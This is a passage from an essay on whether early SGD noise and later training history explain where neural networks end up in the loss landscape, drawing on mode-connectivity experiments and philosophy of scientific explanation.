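Two further experiments suggest that the starting point matters. When Juneja and colleagues trained the new final layer by itself before training the whole network, the gaps shrank and the strong clustering disappeared. Training the final layer alone is a convex problem, so every run should reach a similar solution before the rest of the network begins to change. Removing these early differences seems to have removed most of the later separation. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pre-training and a slightly different training objective, showed no clear clusters, though the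 barriers between its fine-tuned copies were of similar size. It also did better on the misleading examples. Starting from a pre-trained network can therefore leave several strategies possible or make one much more likely.

### Siblings that differ by one disturbance

BERT networks with different random final layers don't start out identical, so the spawn-and-perturb experiments of Kwok and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison. Their two copies of a ResNet-20 differed only by a single disturbance. They aligned the finished copies to test whether the disturbance had only changed the order of the neurons, but alignment didn't reduce the barriers.

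They also compared the copies' internal representations using angular CKA. Suppose we record the output of the network's last main block for many images. Let X and Y be the resulting tables for the two copies, with one row per image, after subtracting each column's average. The distance between them is the angle

θ = arccos( ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An angle of 0 means that the two copies represent the similarities between images in the same way, and π/2 means that their representations are unrelated. Reordering the neurons only reorders the columns, so it can't change the angle.

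The angle was larger when the disturbance was earlier or bigger, and it increased with the barrier. In the ResNets, averaging the predictions of two copies also improved accuracy more when their representations were further apart. So the early disturbance changed more than the order of the neurons, and networks separated by higher barriers tended to differ more. But the angle wasn't zero even without a barrier, so a difference in representation doesn't show that two networks are in different basins.

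Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that a better alignment method might have reduced the barriers. They think this is unlikely, because weight matching usually lowers barriers at least somewhat between networks that started from different random weights, but here it didn't lower them at all. Siblings also start with their neurons in the same positions, so reordering alone could explain a barrier only if training had rearranged the neurons.

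The argument is reasonable, but the size of the network weakens it. Their ResNet-20 had about a million weights, so it was probably about twice the standard width. Kiss and colleagues found that weight matching leaves large barriers at that width even between networks trained from different random weights. It would help to repeat the sibling experiment in the much wider networks we know how to align. If disturbed siblings still had barriers that no alignment could reduce, we could be much more confident that the basins really differ.

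The size of the difference in behaviour is also uncertain. In the 2020 experiments, disagreements between siblings didn't track the barriers. This is consistent with the CKA result, because two networks can represent images differently and still choose the same labels. The MNLI results suggest that differences between basins may be most visible on inputs unlike the training data. For ordinary photographs, at least, there is little evidence that the choice of basin determines which mistakes a network makes.

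### A path that every run shares

The experiments so far trained networks on the same examples repeatedly. Large language models train on most of their data only once, and *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) argues that noise has a different role in this setting. The paper calls training with repeated examples offline learning, and training that uses each example once online learning.

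"Beyond Implicit Bias: The Insignificance of SGD Noise in Online Learning" describes two ways noise could affect training. At a "fork in the road", noise leads training to a different kind of function from the one it would reach without noise. On a "golden path", noisy and noiseless runs learn much the same functions in much the same order, and noise only makes learning slower and less steady. The paper proposes that the golden path is the usual case in online learning.

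To test this, Vyas and colleagues trained some networks with small batches, which give noisy gradients, and others with large batches. The networks included a ResNet-18 trained on five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and GPT-2-small, a 124-million-weight language model trained on web text. In offline learning, the noisier runs often ended with a lower test loss, which is consistent with a fork. In online learning, the less noisy runs had a lower loss at the same number of steps.

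Vyas and colleagues tested whether the quieter runs had reached a lower loss by a route that was closed to the noisy ones. They switched noisy runs to large batches partway through training. One GPT-2 run switched after 2,880 steps, 60 per cent of the way through. Its loss fell quickly, then followed almost the same curve as a run that had used large batches from the start, but later in training. For the ResNet-18, the curves matched without a delay. The noisy runs could therefore still reach the better results.

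Two networks can have the same loss and still give different answers, so they compared predictions too. Let p and q be the probabilities that two networks assign to each possible label or next word. The total variation distance is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5, the distance is 0.2. After the switch to large batches, the average distance between a network that had high noise early in training and one with low noise throughout was almost the same as the distance between two low-noise networks that started from different random weights. By this measure, the early noise left no detectable additional difference in function.

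That comparison doesn't show that all runs learn the same function. Networks with different starting weights already make different predictions, and the baseline would include any functional difference between their basins. The experiment tests whether the *amount* of noise, a systematic cause, has a lasting effect. The particular noise in each run would be a contingent cause, and it could still lead two runs with equally low noise to different basins. In the branching experiment by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, language models copied very early and given different data orders ended up disagreeing almost as much as models with different starting weights, so the differences in this baseline aren't trivial.

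Vyas and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for a loss shaped like a bowl, L(w) = wᵀHw. Each step of noisy descent is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(2Hw(t) + ξ)

where the noise ξ averages to zero. When we average over many runs, the noise drops out and the average follows the noiseless path exactly. This works because the gradient is proportional to w. In a landscape with two wells, half the runs might settle at −1 and half at +1, and their average would be 0, where none of them is. The proof therefore can't rule out forks in a landscape that has more than one valley.

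More recent theory supports a shared path in one simple kind of network. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), Corlouer and colleagues studied deep linear networks, the kind that Kleinman and colleagues used to study critical periods. These networks learn the features of a task one after another, starting with the strongest. Corlouer and colleagues found that SGD noise changed how long each feature took to learn but not the order. They predicted that, with error-free training labels, training with and without this noise would end with the same features at the same strengths. They derived this under simplifying assumptions about the weights, and their simulations showed the same general pattern without those assumptions. They also cite work on a different kind of linear network in which noise does change the final solution, favouring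 one with fewer active weights. The result therefore doesn't hold for all linear networks, and it is weak evidence about forks that depend on nonlinear units.

If the golden path hypothesis is right for some networks, a two-stage explanation doesn't fit them very well. We explain much of a child's height at the age of ten by a pattern of growth that most children share. That height isn't an equilibrium, since the child is still growing, and it isn't mainly the result of accidents in that child's life. Similarly, if we stop training a language model while its loss is still falling, we may be able to explain many of its abilities by how far it has moved along a path common to most runs. The noise in its particular run would explain little about them, and we wouldn't have to assume that the model had reached an equilibrium.

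This is consistent with the text-classifier results, because the BERT networks saw their fine-tuning data several times. The two sets of experiments also measured different things. Vyas and colleagues compared predictions on ordinary test data, and on that kind of data the two MNLI clusters differed in accuracy by only half a percentage point. If an online run had diverged in a similar way, the average distance between predictions might have increased only slightly. A harder test of whether networks trained online share a path would be to compare their predictions on examples designed to expose shortcuts.

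## Whether training converges inside the basin

A two-stage explanation requires training to bring a property to the same value wherever a run is in the basin. Saying that training "converges" could mean that runs end in the same region, at the same point in weight space, or with the same function. Linear mode connectivity supports only the claim about the region. *Model Merging* (2026), an account of methods for combining trained networks, carefully states that after early training, the outcome belongs to a fixed, linearly connected region. Frankle and colleagues often wrote "minimum" instead, which readers can easily picture as a single point.

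A model with two weights shows the difference. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and suppose that every training example has x₂ = 0 and the correct output x₁. Training brings w₁ to 1. Because w₂ has no effect on the training loss, its gradient is zero and it stays where it started. If one run starts with w₂ = 0.3 and another with w₂ = −0.5, the loss is zero along the whole line between their endpoints, so they share a basin. But they end at different points, and on the new input (0, 1) one outputs 0.3 and the other −0.5.

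Rescaling a network's weights, like reordering its neurons, can leave its function unchanged. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them, so doubling all the weights just before such a layer doesn't change the output. The weights can therefore keep moving while the function stays the same.

### How long the starting point matters

Near the bottom of a basin, we can treat each direction separately. Let w be the distance from the bottom along a direction with curvature h, so that the loss is hw²/2. One step of SGD gives

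w(t+1) = w(t) − η(h·w(t) + ξ(t))

where the noise ξ averages to zero. After t steps,

w(t) = (1 − ηh)^t · w(0) − η Σ (1 − ηh)^(t−1−s) · ξ(s)

with the sum running from s = 0 to t − 1. The effect of the starting point shrinks roughly as exp(−ηht), falling to about 37 per cent after 1/(ηh) steps. Each random kick fades at the same rate. In a steep direction, only the last few kicks affect the final position, while in a flat one the kicks from the whole run add up. Siblings start from the same w(0), so in this model accumulated noise is the only thing that separates them.

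With η = 0.1, the effect of the starting point fades in about 10 steps if h = 1, but takes about a million steps if h = 0.00001. A standard ResNet-20 run has only 63,000 steps, and its learning rate drops to 0.01 and then 0.001. The table shows how much of a displacement present at step 2,000, when siblings start to agree, would remain at the end of that schedule. Momentum carries part of each step into the next, and at the common setting of 0.9 it makes the steps about ten times as effective.

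| Curvature h | Steps to fade at η = 0.1 | Share left, no momentum | Share left, momentum 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 4% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 73% | 4% |
| 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 97% | 73% |

How much history survives therefore depends on how many directions are flat, and most seem to be. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) summarises measurements in which the Hessian of a trained network has a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero.

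The table leaves out weight decay, which in effect adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.0005 and η = 0.1, even w₂ in the two-weight example would shrink towards zero over about 1/(ηλ) = 20,000 steps, so the two runs would eventually give the same output on the new input. Weight decay can thus erase early history in directions that the data don't influence, although siblings would still differ because of more recent noise.

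### Settling into a distribution

At a constant learning rate, the noise never lets w come to rest at the bottom. Instead w settles into a stationary distribution, a fixed spread of positions around the bottom. If the noise has variance s², the variance of w approaches

ηs² / (h(2 − ηh)) ≈ ηs²/(2h)

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived the version for many dimensions. The distribution is Gaussian, and its covariance Σ satisfies

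ΣA + AΣ = (η/S) BBᵀ

where A is the Hessian, S the batch size and BBᵀ the covariance of the gradient noise from a single example. In one dimension this reduces to the approximate variance above. Nothing in the equation refers to the starting point, so it gives an equilibrium explanation of the spread of outcomes. It doesn't explain why one particular run stopped at one particular place within that spread.

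The derivation assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is the same throughout the region, and that the steps are small enough to approximate as continuous motion. It also assumes that the loss is quadratic and curves upward in every direction, since there is no stationary distribution along a perfectly flat direction. Mandt and colleagues checked their predictions on simple models such as linear regression on a wine-quality dataset, and they accept that the assumptions often fail early in training. *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) cites evidence that similar assumptions about the noise and the loss often fail for VGG-16 and a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

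If a network's weights have settled into a stationary distribution, the distance between the weights at two times should level off as the time gap grows. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for thousands of epochs, and the distance kept growing and became about as large as the weights themselves. Kunin and colleagues resumed training five ImageNet networks whose performance had already converged. Over ten more epochs, the length of each step stayed roughly constant while the networks kept moving further from where they were when training resumed.

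The steep directions fit the theory better. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, s² = σ²h, then the variance of w is about ησ²/2 regardless of h. Kunin and colleagues plotted the path of a ResNet-18 along its steepest and thirtieth steepest directions. The curvatures differed about sixfold, and the path spread about equally along both. The simplest reading is that the network had reached something like equilibrium in steep directions and kept moving along flatter ones, but the plot covered only two directions out of millions.

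### Whether functions settle before weights do

Li and colleagues make the stronger conjecture that a network with normalisation and weight decay reaches an equilibrium distribution over functions in roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. This distribution would depend only on the product ηλ, not on what happened at earlier learning rates. Part of the intuition is that each step shrinks the existing weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ, so the direct contribution of old gradients fades over that period.

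If the conjecture is right, enough training at a high learning rate would erase a great deal of history. This would fit Pawlak's finding that a learning-rate restart removed most of the damage from early blur. Theoretical work on a simplified model also gives it some support. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that SGD at a constant learning rate minimises

F = U − TS

where U is the average training loss, S now stands for the entropy of the weights (a measure of their spread), and T is a "temperature" that rises with the learning rate. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) shows that in an idealised normalised network, T depends on the learning rate and weight decay only through their product.

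Two runs drawn from the same distribution can still compute different functions. Li and colleagues also point out that the weights continue to depend on their history after a normal training run, since averaging networks from different initialisations fails.

Ordinary schedules also leave little time for the later equilibria. Take λ = 0.0005 and the ResNet-20 schedule:

| Learning rate | Steps available | 1/(ηλ), no momentum | With momentum 0.9 |
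|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 16,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 15,000 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |

On this estimate, the network may reach equilibrium during the first stage, but the last stage is far too short for it to reach a new one. Late in training, the weights mostly stop moving because the steps have become tiny, not because they have reached a resting point. The final network therefore still depends on where the noise had put it when the learning rate fell.

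### How noise acts along a level floor

So far the curvature has been constant along each direction. In the toy model of Di Carlo and colleagues, it varies along the floor of a valley:

V(x, y) = g(y)x²/2

The coordinate y runs along the floor, where x = 0 and the loss is zero everywhere. The function g(y) gives the steepness of the walls. Suppose noise of strength T acts on both coordinates, and that x settles much faster than y moves. For a given y, the variance of x is then T/g(y), and the average force on y is

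−½ g′(y)⟨x²⟩ = −(T/2) · g′(y)/g(y)

This is the force that a slope of height

V_eff(y) = (T/2) ln g(y)

would produce. Although the floor is level, noise pushes y towards places where the walls are less steep. Di Carlo and colleagues call this an entropic force, because it comes from the noise and vanishes when T = 0.

Their paper gives V_eff as T ln g(y), but it should be (T/2) ln g(y). They apparently lost the factor of one half in V when they took the derivative. The joint equilibrium density of x and y is proportional to exp(−g(y)x²/2T), and integrating over x leaves a density proportional to 1/√g(y), whereas T ln g(y) would give 1/g(y). If the walls are four times as steep in the middle of the valley as at its ends, y is half as likely to be at a given point in the middle as at one of the ends, not a quarter as likely. The error doubles the force but doesn't change its direction, and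 the experiments don't depend on the formula.

A factor of two is small, but a network has many steep directions and their factors multiply. If twenty directions all steepen fourfold, the middle is about a million times less likely than the ends. The toy model also treats the noise as unrelated to the curvature. If the noise variance is instead proportional to the curvature, as Kunin and colleagues assumed, the variance of x is the same everywhere and the force on y is proportional to −g′(y), so it still points towards the flatter end.

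To look for this force in real networks, Di Carlo and colleagues joined pairs of separately trained Wide ResNets by curved paths of low loss. The loss along these paths was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose in the middle. They then placed networks at points on a path and trained them with SGD, moving them back onto the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made the drift faster, as we'd expect if noise causes it.

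Networks that weren't moved back onto the path wandered off it in other directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a force along these paths, but weaker evidence that this force confines an ordinary training run. Di Carlo and colleagues also acknowledge that their method of finding paths may favour certain kinds of path.

The curvature result for siblings matters more here. As the split came later in training, the loss barrier between ResNet-20 siblings shrank faster than the bump in curvature, and the same happened with ResNet-110. For late splits, the curvature varied more along the line than the loss did, in relative terms. (A doubling of curvature and a doubling of loss needn't affect training equally, so the point at which one ratio overtakes the other has no special meaning.)

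Two siblings in the same loss basin may therefore occupy separate flat patches with a more sharply curved stretch between them. Noise would tend to keep each sibling in its own patch and so preserve the difference between them. If so, SGD noise can still be determining where in the basin a run will end up after the basin itself is settled. Nobody has yet tested this by disturbing late-split siblings and checking whether they return to their own patches.

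### Different answers from the same basin

*Deep Ensembles* (2019) followed a curved low-loss path between two separately trained image classifiers. Accuracy stayed high along the path, but the predictions changed. The two classifiers were in different basins, though networks within a single basin also differ.

In pruned ResNet-20s, siblings agreed more once they were stable. They gave different labels to about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images when the surviving weights were reset to initialisation, but to only about 350 when the weights were reset to a later, stable checkpoint. Part of this fall comes from better accuracy, since two networks can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Frankle and colleagues allowed for this by dividing each count by the largest possible one, and the share still fell from 50 to 21 per cent. Stability therefore brought the siblings' functions closer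 together, unlike in the unpruned networks, but did not make them identical.

*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* reports that networks from the same basin share mistakes more often than networks from different basins. This is some evidence that the basin partly determines which mistakes a network makes. However, larger batches and lower learning rates favoured connectivity and also made networks more alike, so the basin may not be the cause. In some cases, accuracy dropped by up to 15 per cent between two networks even though the loss barrier was small (0.1 to 1). Whether accuracy is constant throughout a basin therefore depends on how strictly we define the basin.

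*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) examines how varied the functions in one basin can be. An ensemble, which pools the predictions of several networks, works best when its members make different mistakes. Ensembles built within one basin usually did worse than ensembles of separately trained networks, and greater connectivity came with less variety. For convolutional networks, the gap nearly closed when the members learned to imitate networks from other basins while staying in their own. A single basin can therefore contain a wide variety of good functions, though ordinary training seems to find only some of them. Any tendency of siblings to agree must then come from how training moves within the basin rather than from the basin's boundaries.

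Other evidence shows that early history can affect a network's answers long after its accuracy has recovered. In the single-author preprint *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST, with both networks in a pair starting from the same initial weights. One learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order.

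Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs matched within 10,000 steps, and at that point they disagreed on an average of 3.06 per cent of images. In a longer run with five pairs, the disagreement was still 2.93 per cent after 50,000 shared steps, when the average error rates were about 1.5 and 1.7 per cent. If Mutlu measured the disagreement and error rates on the same images, the disagreement couldn't have exceeded about 3.2 per cent, the sum of the two error rates, so the networks in a pair made almost entirely different mistakes. This is surprising, because some handwritten digits are hard for nearly any network, and is worth checking.

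The preprint doesn't compare networks with the same task order but different shuffling, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is specific to the early order. Mutlu doesn't claim that the two networks in a pair share a basin, and they may well be in different ones, since their training differed from the first step. The networks had no normalisation or weight decay, so the result doesn't contradict the conjecture of Li and colleagues. It does show that two networks can still give different answers after 50,000 identical steps.

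### Why averaging weights works

People often improve a network by averaging its weights with those of others in the same basin. *DART* (2023), for instance, trains varied copies from a common start, averages them, and repeats. In the local model, averaging can work even if the copies are not all approaching the same point.

Suppose that n networks are scattered independently, with variance v, around the bottom of a steep direction with curvature h. Each has an expected excess loss of hv/2. Their average has variance v/n, so its expected excess loss is hv/(2n). Averaging ten networks therefore removes nine-tenths of the loss caused by noise in that direction. In a flat direction, the average has almost no excess loss, however far apart the networks are. This reasoning fails for networks in different basins, because their average can land on the ridge between them.

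Averaging can therefore succeed even when the networks have not converged in the flat directions. Li and colleagues found that averaging two networks from the same run raised test accuracy by about two percentage points, even though the distance between such networks was still growing.

Averaging may also combine what different networks have learned. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found higher accuracy inside the region spanned by siblings than at the siblings themselves, and only a fraction of the siblings' correct predictions were common to all of them. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that entropic barriers can separate the networks being averaged. If so, noisy training would be unlikely to find the point between them, and might not stay there if it did.

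### What is left to learn after commitment

Whether training converges after commitment matters more if much of the learning is still to come. We can estimate how much is left from the error rates in the 2020 experiments. Random guessing gives an error of 90 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 99.9 per cent on ImageNet. Measured from those baselines, about 14 per cent of Inception-v3's total reduction in error came after it became stable, as did 16 per cent of VGG-16's, 20 per cent of ResNet-20's and 41 per cent of ResNet-50's. The later gains are also on the harder images.

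Some of this improvement may be convergence. In the local model, noise in a steep direction adds about ηs²/4 to the average loss, whatever the curvature. Reducing the learning rate η tenfold reduces this excess tenfold, because the network settles closer to the bottom of the basin. The average drop is the same for every run with the same settings and noise, so we can explain it without the run's history.

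Movement along the floor needs a different explanation. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) pictures the landscape as a river valley, with steep sides and a riverbed that slopes gently downhill. Its simplest example is the loss

L(x₁, x₂) = γx₁²/2 − x₂

In the steep direction, x₁ settles close to zero wherever it starts. Along the river, x₂ increases by η at every step and never settles. Two runs with the same schedule that start one unit apart in x₂ stay one unit apart. Equilibrium explains x₁, while x₂ depends on where the run started and on the sum of its learning rates. A real loss can't fall forever, but a run can easily end while the loss is still falling. If ResNet-50 spends the four-fifths of training after commitment moving down such a river, its final accuracy depends partly on when training stops.

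## Whether the findings support a two-stage explanation

The argument for a two-stage explanation of some property of a trained network has four premises: early SGD noise affects which basin the network ends up in, later SGD noise doesn't, the property differs between basins, and training brings the property to the same value within a given basin.

There is good evidence that early noise changes the basin in image classifiers such as ResNet-20, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. LeNet, which was stable from initialisation, is an exception, as are most image classifiers fine-tuned from a well-trained network. The evidence that late noise leaves the basin unchanged is nearly as good, though the barrier in Inception-v3's training error never quite disappeared. For language models during pre-training, nobody has measured the barriers that would test either premise.

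Whether a property differs between basins, and whether it converges within one, depends on which property we choose. The argument also needs all four premises to hold for the same network and the same property, and no experiment has yet shown this. The evidence so far comes from different networks. For ResNet-20, the time of commitment is well measured, but there is little sign that networks in different basins classify ordinary photographs differently. The BERT text classifiers form clusters that clearly behave differently, but they started with different final layers as well as receiving different noise, and the check that they had settled into their clusters used another task.

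### Which properties need which history

We can sort properties by whether they vary between basins and whether they vary within one. If a property varies in neither way, we don't need a run's history to explain it. If it varies only between basins, the two-stage explanation fits. If it varies within a basin, we also need to know what happened after the run committed to its basin.

The answers come in degrees, and a standard result in statistics lets us measure them. Let Y be the value of the property in a randomly chosen run, and B the basin that the run reaches. Then

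Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | B]) + E[Var(Y | B)]

The first term is the variance of the basin averages, and the second is the average variance within a basin. A two-stage explanation works to the extent that the first term makes up most of the total variance.

The final accuracy of unpruned ResNet-20s varied by only about 0.1 percentage points in total, so neither term can be large.

The BERT networks are the best example we have of basins that differ in behaviour, and the variance in their scores on misleading sentences is large both between clusters and within them. The larger cluster had 88 networks with an average score of 30.1 per cent, and the smaller had 12 with an average of 9.6. The variance between clusters is therefore 0.88 × 0.12 × 20.5², or about 44 squared percentage points. The standard deviation in the larger cluster was 11 points, which adds 0.88 × 11², or about 106, to the variance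 within clusters. Even if the networks in the smaller cluster all had the same score, the choice of cluster would account for only about 30 per cent of the variance.

If runs from the same basin disagree about an image as often as runs from different basins, the choice of basin doesn't help explain single predictions. This was nearly the case for unpruned ResNet-20s and VGG-16s, whose siblings disagreed on roughly as many images after commitment as before it. In pruned ResNet-20s, disagreements fell by about two-thirds once the siblings shared a basin. But siblings that share a basin also share a checkpoint, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the basin.

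| Property | Varies between basins? | Varies within a basin? | What the explanation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy, unpruned ResNet-20 | barely | barely | an equilibrium, or a path that all runs share |
| Strategy on misleading sentences, BERT | yes | yes, considerably | early history for part of it, later history for the rest |
| Exact weights | yes | yes | the whole history |
| Prediction for an easy image | no | no | an equilibrium, or a path that all runs share |
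| Prediction for a disputed image | sometimes | yes | later history, and sometimes early history |

None of these properties varies only between basins, so none of them fits the two-stage form exactly. The BERT networks' strategy comes closest.

A coarser description may fit better. In the example of the two wells, the sign of x depended only on early history, even when its exact value didn't. Similarly, we could ask only whether a BERT network scores above or below 15 per cent on misleading sentences. But if the scores in the larger cluster follow a bell curve, seven or eight of its 88 networks would still fall below that line, so the coarser description would reduce the effect of variation within the cluster without removing it.

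### Equilibrium alone

Someone who prefers equilibrium explanations could reply that we've mostly been asking the wrong question, because engineers usually want to know why this kind of network reaches about 91.7 per cent accuracy on this kind of data, rather than why one particular run did. A list of batches is useless for explaining that general result.

Rice defends explanations of this sort with examples from biology called optimality models, which work out the best available trait under given constraints. One concerns dung flies, which mate for 36 minutes on average. The biologist G. A. Parker found that a male spends about 156 minutes per cycle searching for females and guarding them. If he mates for c minutes and fertilises f(c) eggs, his rate is

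f(c) / (156 + c)

Longer mating fertilises more eggs, but with diminishing returns. Parker measured the curve and found that the fertilisation rate is highest when mating lasts 41 minutes, which is fairly close to how long the flies actually mate. If selection favours a higher rate and nothing else interferes, a population should end up mating for about 41 minutes, however long its ancestors mated.

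Rice argues that leaving out the actual history often makes such an explanation better, because it then applies to populations with quite different pasts.

This is a good account of why we shouldn't explain ResNet-20's accuracy by its batch order. But the analogy is incomplete, because Parker could calculate 41 minutes from a model and nobody has a comparable model for calculating 91.7 per cent. We know that the accuracy is insensitive to noise, and we can reasonably guess that some equilibrium is responsible, but it would be just as insensitive if every run followed the same path and stopped at the same time. In *Optimality Explanations* (2012), Rice himself warns that a model can predict an outcome correctly without explaining it, because it may misrepresent why the system gets there.

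Equilibrium alone also can't explain why turning on weight decay late does lasting harm. For properties that vary between runs, such as the BERT networks' strategies, it can at most show which outcomes are possible.

### History throughout

At the other extreme, Saphra holds that we should study how a network developed before we trust an explanation of how it works. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism* opens with the example of the cuckoo, whose chicks are fed by other birds. Europeans once thought these birds were being hospitable, and we can tell that the cuckoo is exploiting them only from the history of the species. Structures in a trained network may similarly mislead us. A structure could be vestigial, meaning that it was useful earlier in training but no longer does anything, or it could be a side effect that never did anything.

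Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* gives an example. Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. When researchers prevented these neurons from developing during training, performance improved. Looking only at the finished network would have wrongly suggested that it needed them.

This case for history doesn't depend on basins, and it fits the lower rows of the table well. If the weights' position along flat directions reflects noise from the whole run, an explanation of the exact weights has to include late events as well as early ones. So does an explanation of a disputed prediction that changes between siblings in one basin.

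However, using history as evidence is different from citing it as a cause. The experiment on selective neurons used an intervention during training to find out what the neurons do. The conclusion that the network doesn't need them is about the network's function, not about a particular event in any run. Saphra accepts that some claims about finished networks, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, require no observation of training.

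Much of the history Saphra describes is also common to many runs. She mentions that in masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words, one kind of internal structure appeared just before a sharp improvement on difficult grammar. That order helps explain how the ability arises, but it doesn't depend on the accidents of one run. Saphra does think small accidents early in training can have effects a model can't recover from. She also told Quanta Magazine that early events one expects to matter a lot sometimes don't, which is a fair summary of the experimental record. So her argument gives us good reason to examine training, but it doesn't show that contingent history explains most of what we find there.

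### A single causal account

Both views assume that equilibrium and history provide different kinds of explanation. Many philosophers would say that both explanations are causal, in which case a two-stage explanation isn't a mixture of kinds.

Potochnik, in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, gives the example of a cup of coffee that is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit because it has been sitting for hours in a 70-degree room. This explanation omits the coffee's original temperature and how it cooled, but it still identifies a cause, because changing the room's temperature would change the temperature at which the coffee settles, whether it started hot or cold. Kuorikoski made this argument for equilibrium explanations in general in 2007, drawing on James Woodward's view that a causal explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if we had intervened on its causes.

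We can apply this test to the two wells by letting their distance from the centre be a, so that the landscape is

V(x) = (x² − a²)²/4

The final position is then x = s·a, where s is +1 or −1 depending on which side of the ridge x ends up on. An early kick can change s, and moving the wells changes a. Both are causes in Woodward's sense, and the same formula gives the effect of each.

Michael Strevens reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. We start with everything that causally influenced an event, then remove or weaken each detail as far as we can while what remains still guarantees the event. To explain why a window broke, we need to include that a rock hit it with enough momentum, but not the rock's exact mass. To explain the exact pattern of the fragments, we'd have to keep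 much more detail.

Suppose we start with a description of every batch in a ResNet-20 run. To explain the basin, we can replace the description of the batches after step 2,000 with "noise of the ordinary kind", but we have to keep detailed information about the earlier ones. To explain overall accuracy, we can make the description of the early batches less specific too. To explain the exact weights, we have to keep almost all the detail. A single rule therefore produces each of the patterns in the table, and we get the two-stage explanation when the details that matter are concentrated at the beginning. This is a strong point in favour of the causal account.

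Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, offers another way to relate the parts of the explanation. Suppose Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches it. Joan's catch is a reason why the window is intact. Jill's throw is the reason why the catch counts as a reason, but it isn't itself a reason why the window is intact. Skow thinks Fisher's argument about the sex ratio works similarly. The ratio is now even because the population was never all male or all female in the past, and Fisher's argument explains why that was enough. In a network, the corresponding reason why a run ended in a certain basin is that its weights were in a certain range at the time of commitment. The convergence that follows explains why being in that range was enough.

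Rice objects to the causal reading. Strevens says that explaining a ball's position at the bottom of a basin by equilibrium still conveys something about its history, namely that it started somewhere on the lip. Rice replies that if the explanation worked by conveying a little causal history, conveying more should improve it, and often it doesn't. Potochnik has a good answer. She thinks an explanation should include both what the outcome depends on and how widely that dependence holds. Adding the coffee's original temperature can hide the fact that any original temperature would have led to the same outcome. So someone with a causal account can prefer the shorter explanation and still treat it as causal.

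On Strevens's version, we may not be able to shorten the early part of the explanation much, because he doesn't let us merge very different causes into one, such as a rock and a sonic boom that could each break the window. Changing a single weight in a ResNet-20 at initialisation was enough to send it to another basin, so the sequences of batches that lead to one basin may be scattered among sequences that lead to others, with nothing simple in common. If so, the best we could do might be to list the batches. Nobody has mapped which disturbances lead to which basin, so we don't know how bad this problem is.

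If the causal account is right, and I think it mostly is, "two-stage" describes when the events that made a difference happened and how precisely we need to specify them, rather than a special kind of explanation. That is still a substantive claim, and the experiments on commitment are the way to test it.

### Explaining the odds

We could also explain how often each basin occurs instead of explaining individual runs. Of the 100 MNLI networks, 12 ended in the smaller cluster. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so we can say with some confidence that a network is less likely to end in the smaller cluster, but we can't give the exact probability.

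A statistical explanation would identify what determines these odds. Training BERT's new final layer alone before the rest removed the strong clustering, and RoBERTa had no clear clusters, so the starting point evidently matters. Yang and colleagues' finding that noise tends to move runs towards flatter valleys is another such explanation. These explanations don't depend on the history of any particular run, and they apply to future runs as well as past ones. The statistical account is probably the most useful of the four for someone choosing a training recipe.

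The odds are less satisfying as an explanation of a single case. Potochnik imagines a teenager with a gene variant that makes people more likely to start smoking. The variant is one of the causes, but hardly an adequate explanation of why she smokes. Similarly, a 12 per cent chance of ending in the smaller cluster doesn't explain why *this* network ended there and its neighbour didn't.

The history of a training run explains why the run ended where it did. The "random" choices in training come from a computer program that repeats them if given the same starting number, and when Kwok and colleagues made the arithmetic repeatable as well, undisturbed copies finished with identical weights. Training therefore differs from some physical events, such as the decay of a particular atom at a particular moment, which may have no explanation beyond the odds. The statistical account can leave out this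 history when we're interested in the whole population, but not when we ask about one network.

### Precedents in biology and politics

Explanations in other fields have long combined chance and convergence. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured the possible genetic make-ups of a population as a landscape in which height represents fitness. Selection moves a population uphill to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest one. In a small population, chance changes in gene frequencies, called drift, can carry the population down across a valley to the slopes of another peak, where selection moves it uphill again. Selection explains why a population is at the top of a peak, but we may need drift to explain why it is on that peak rather than another.

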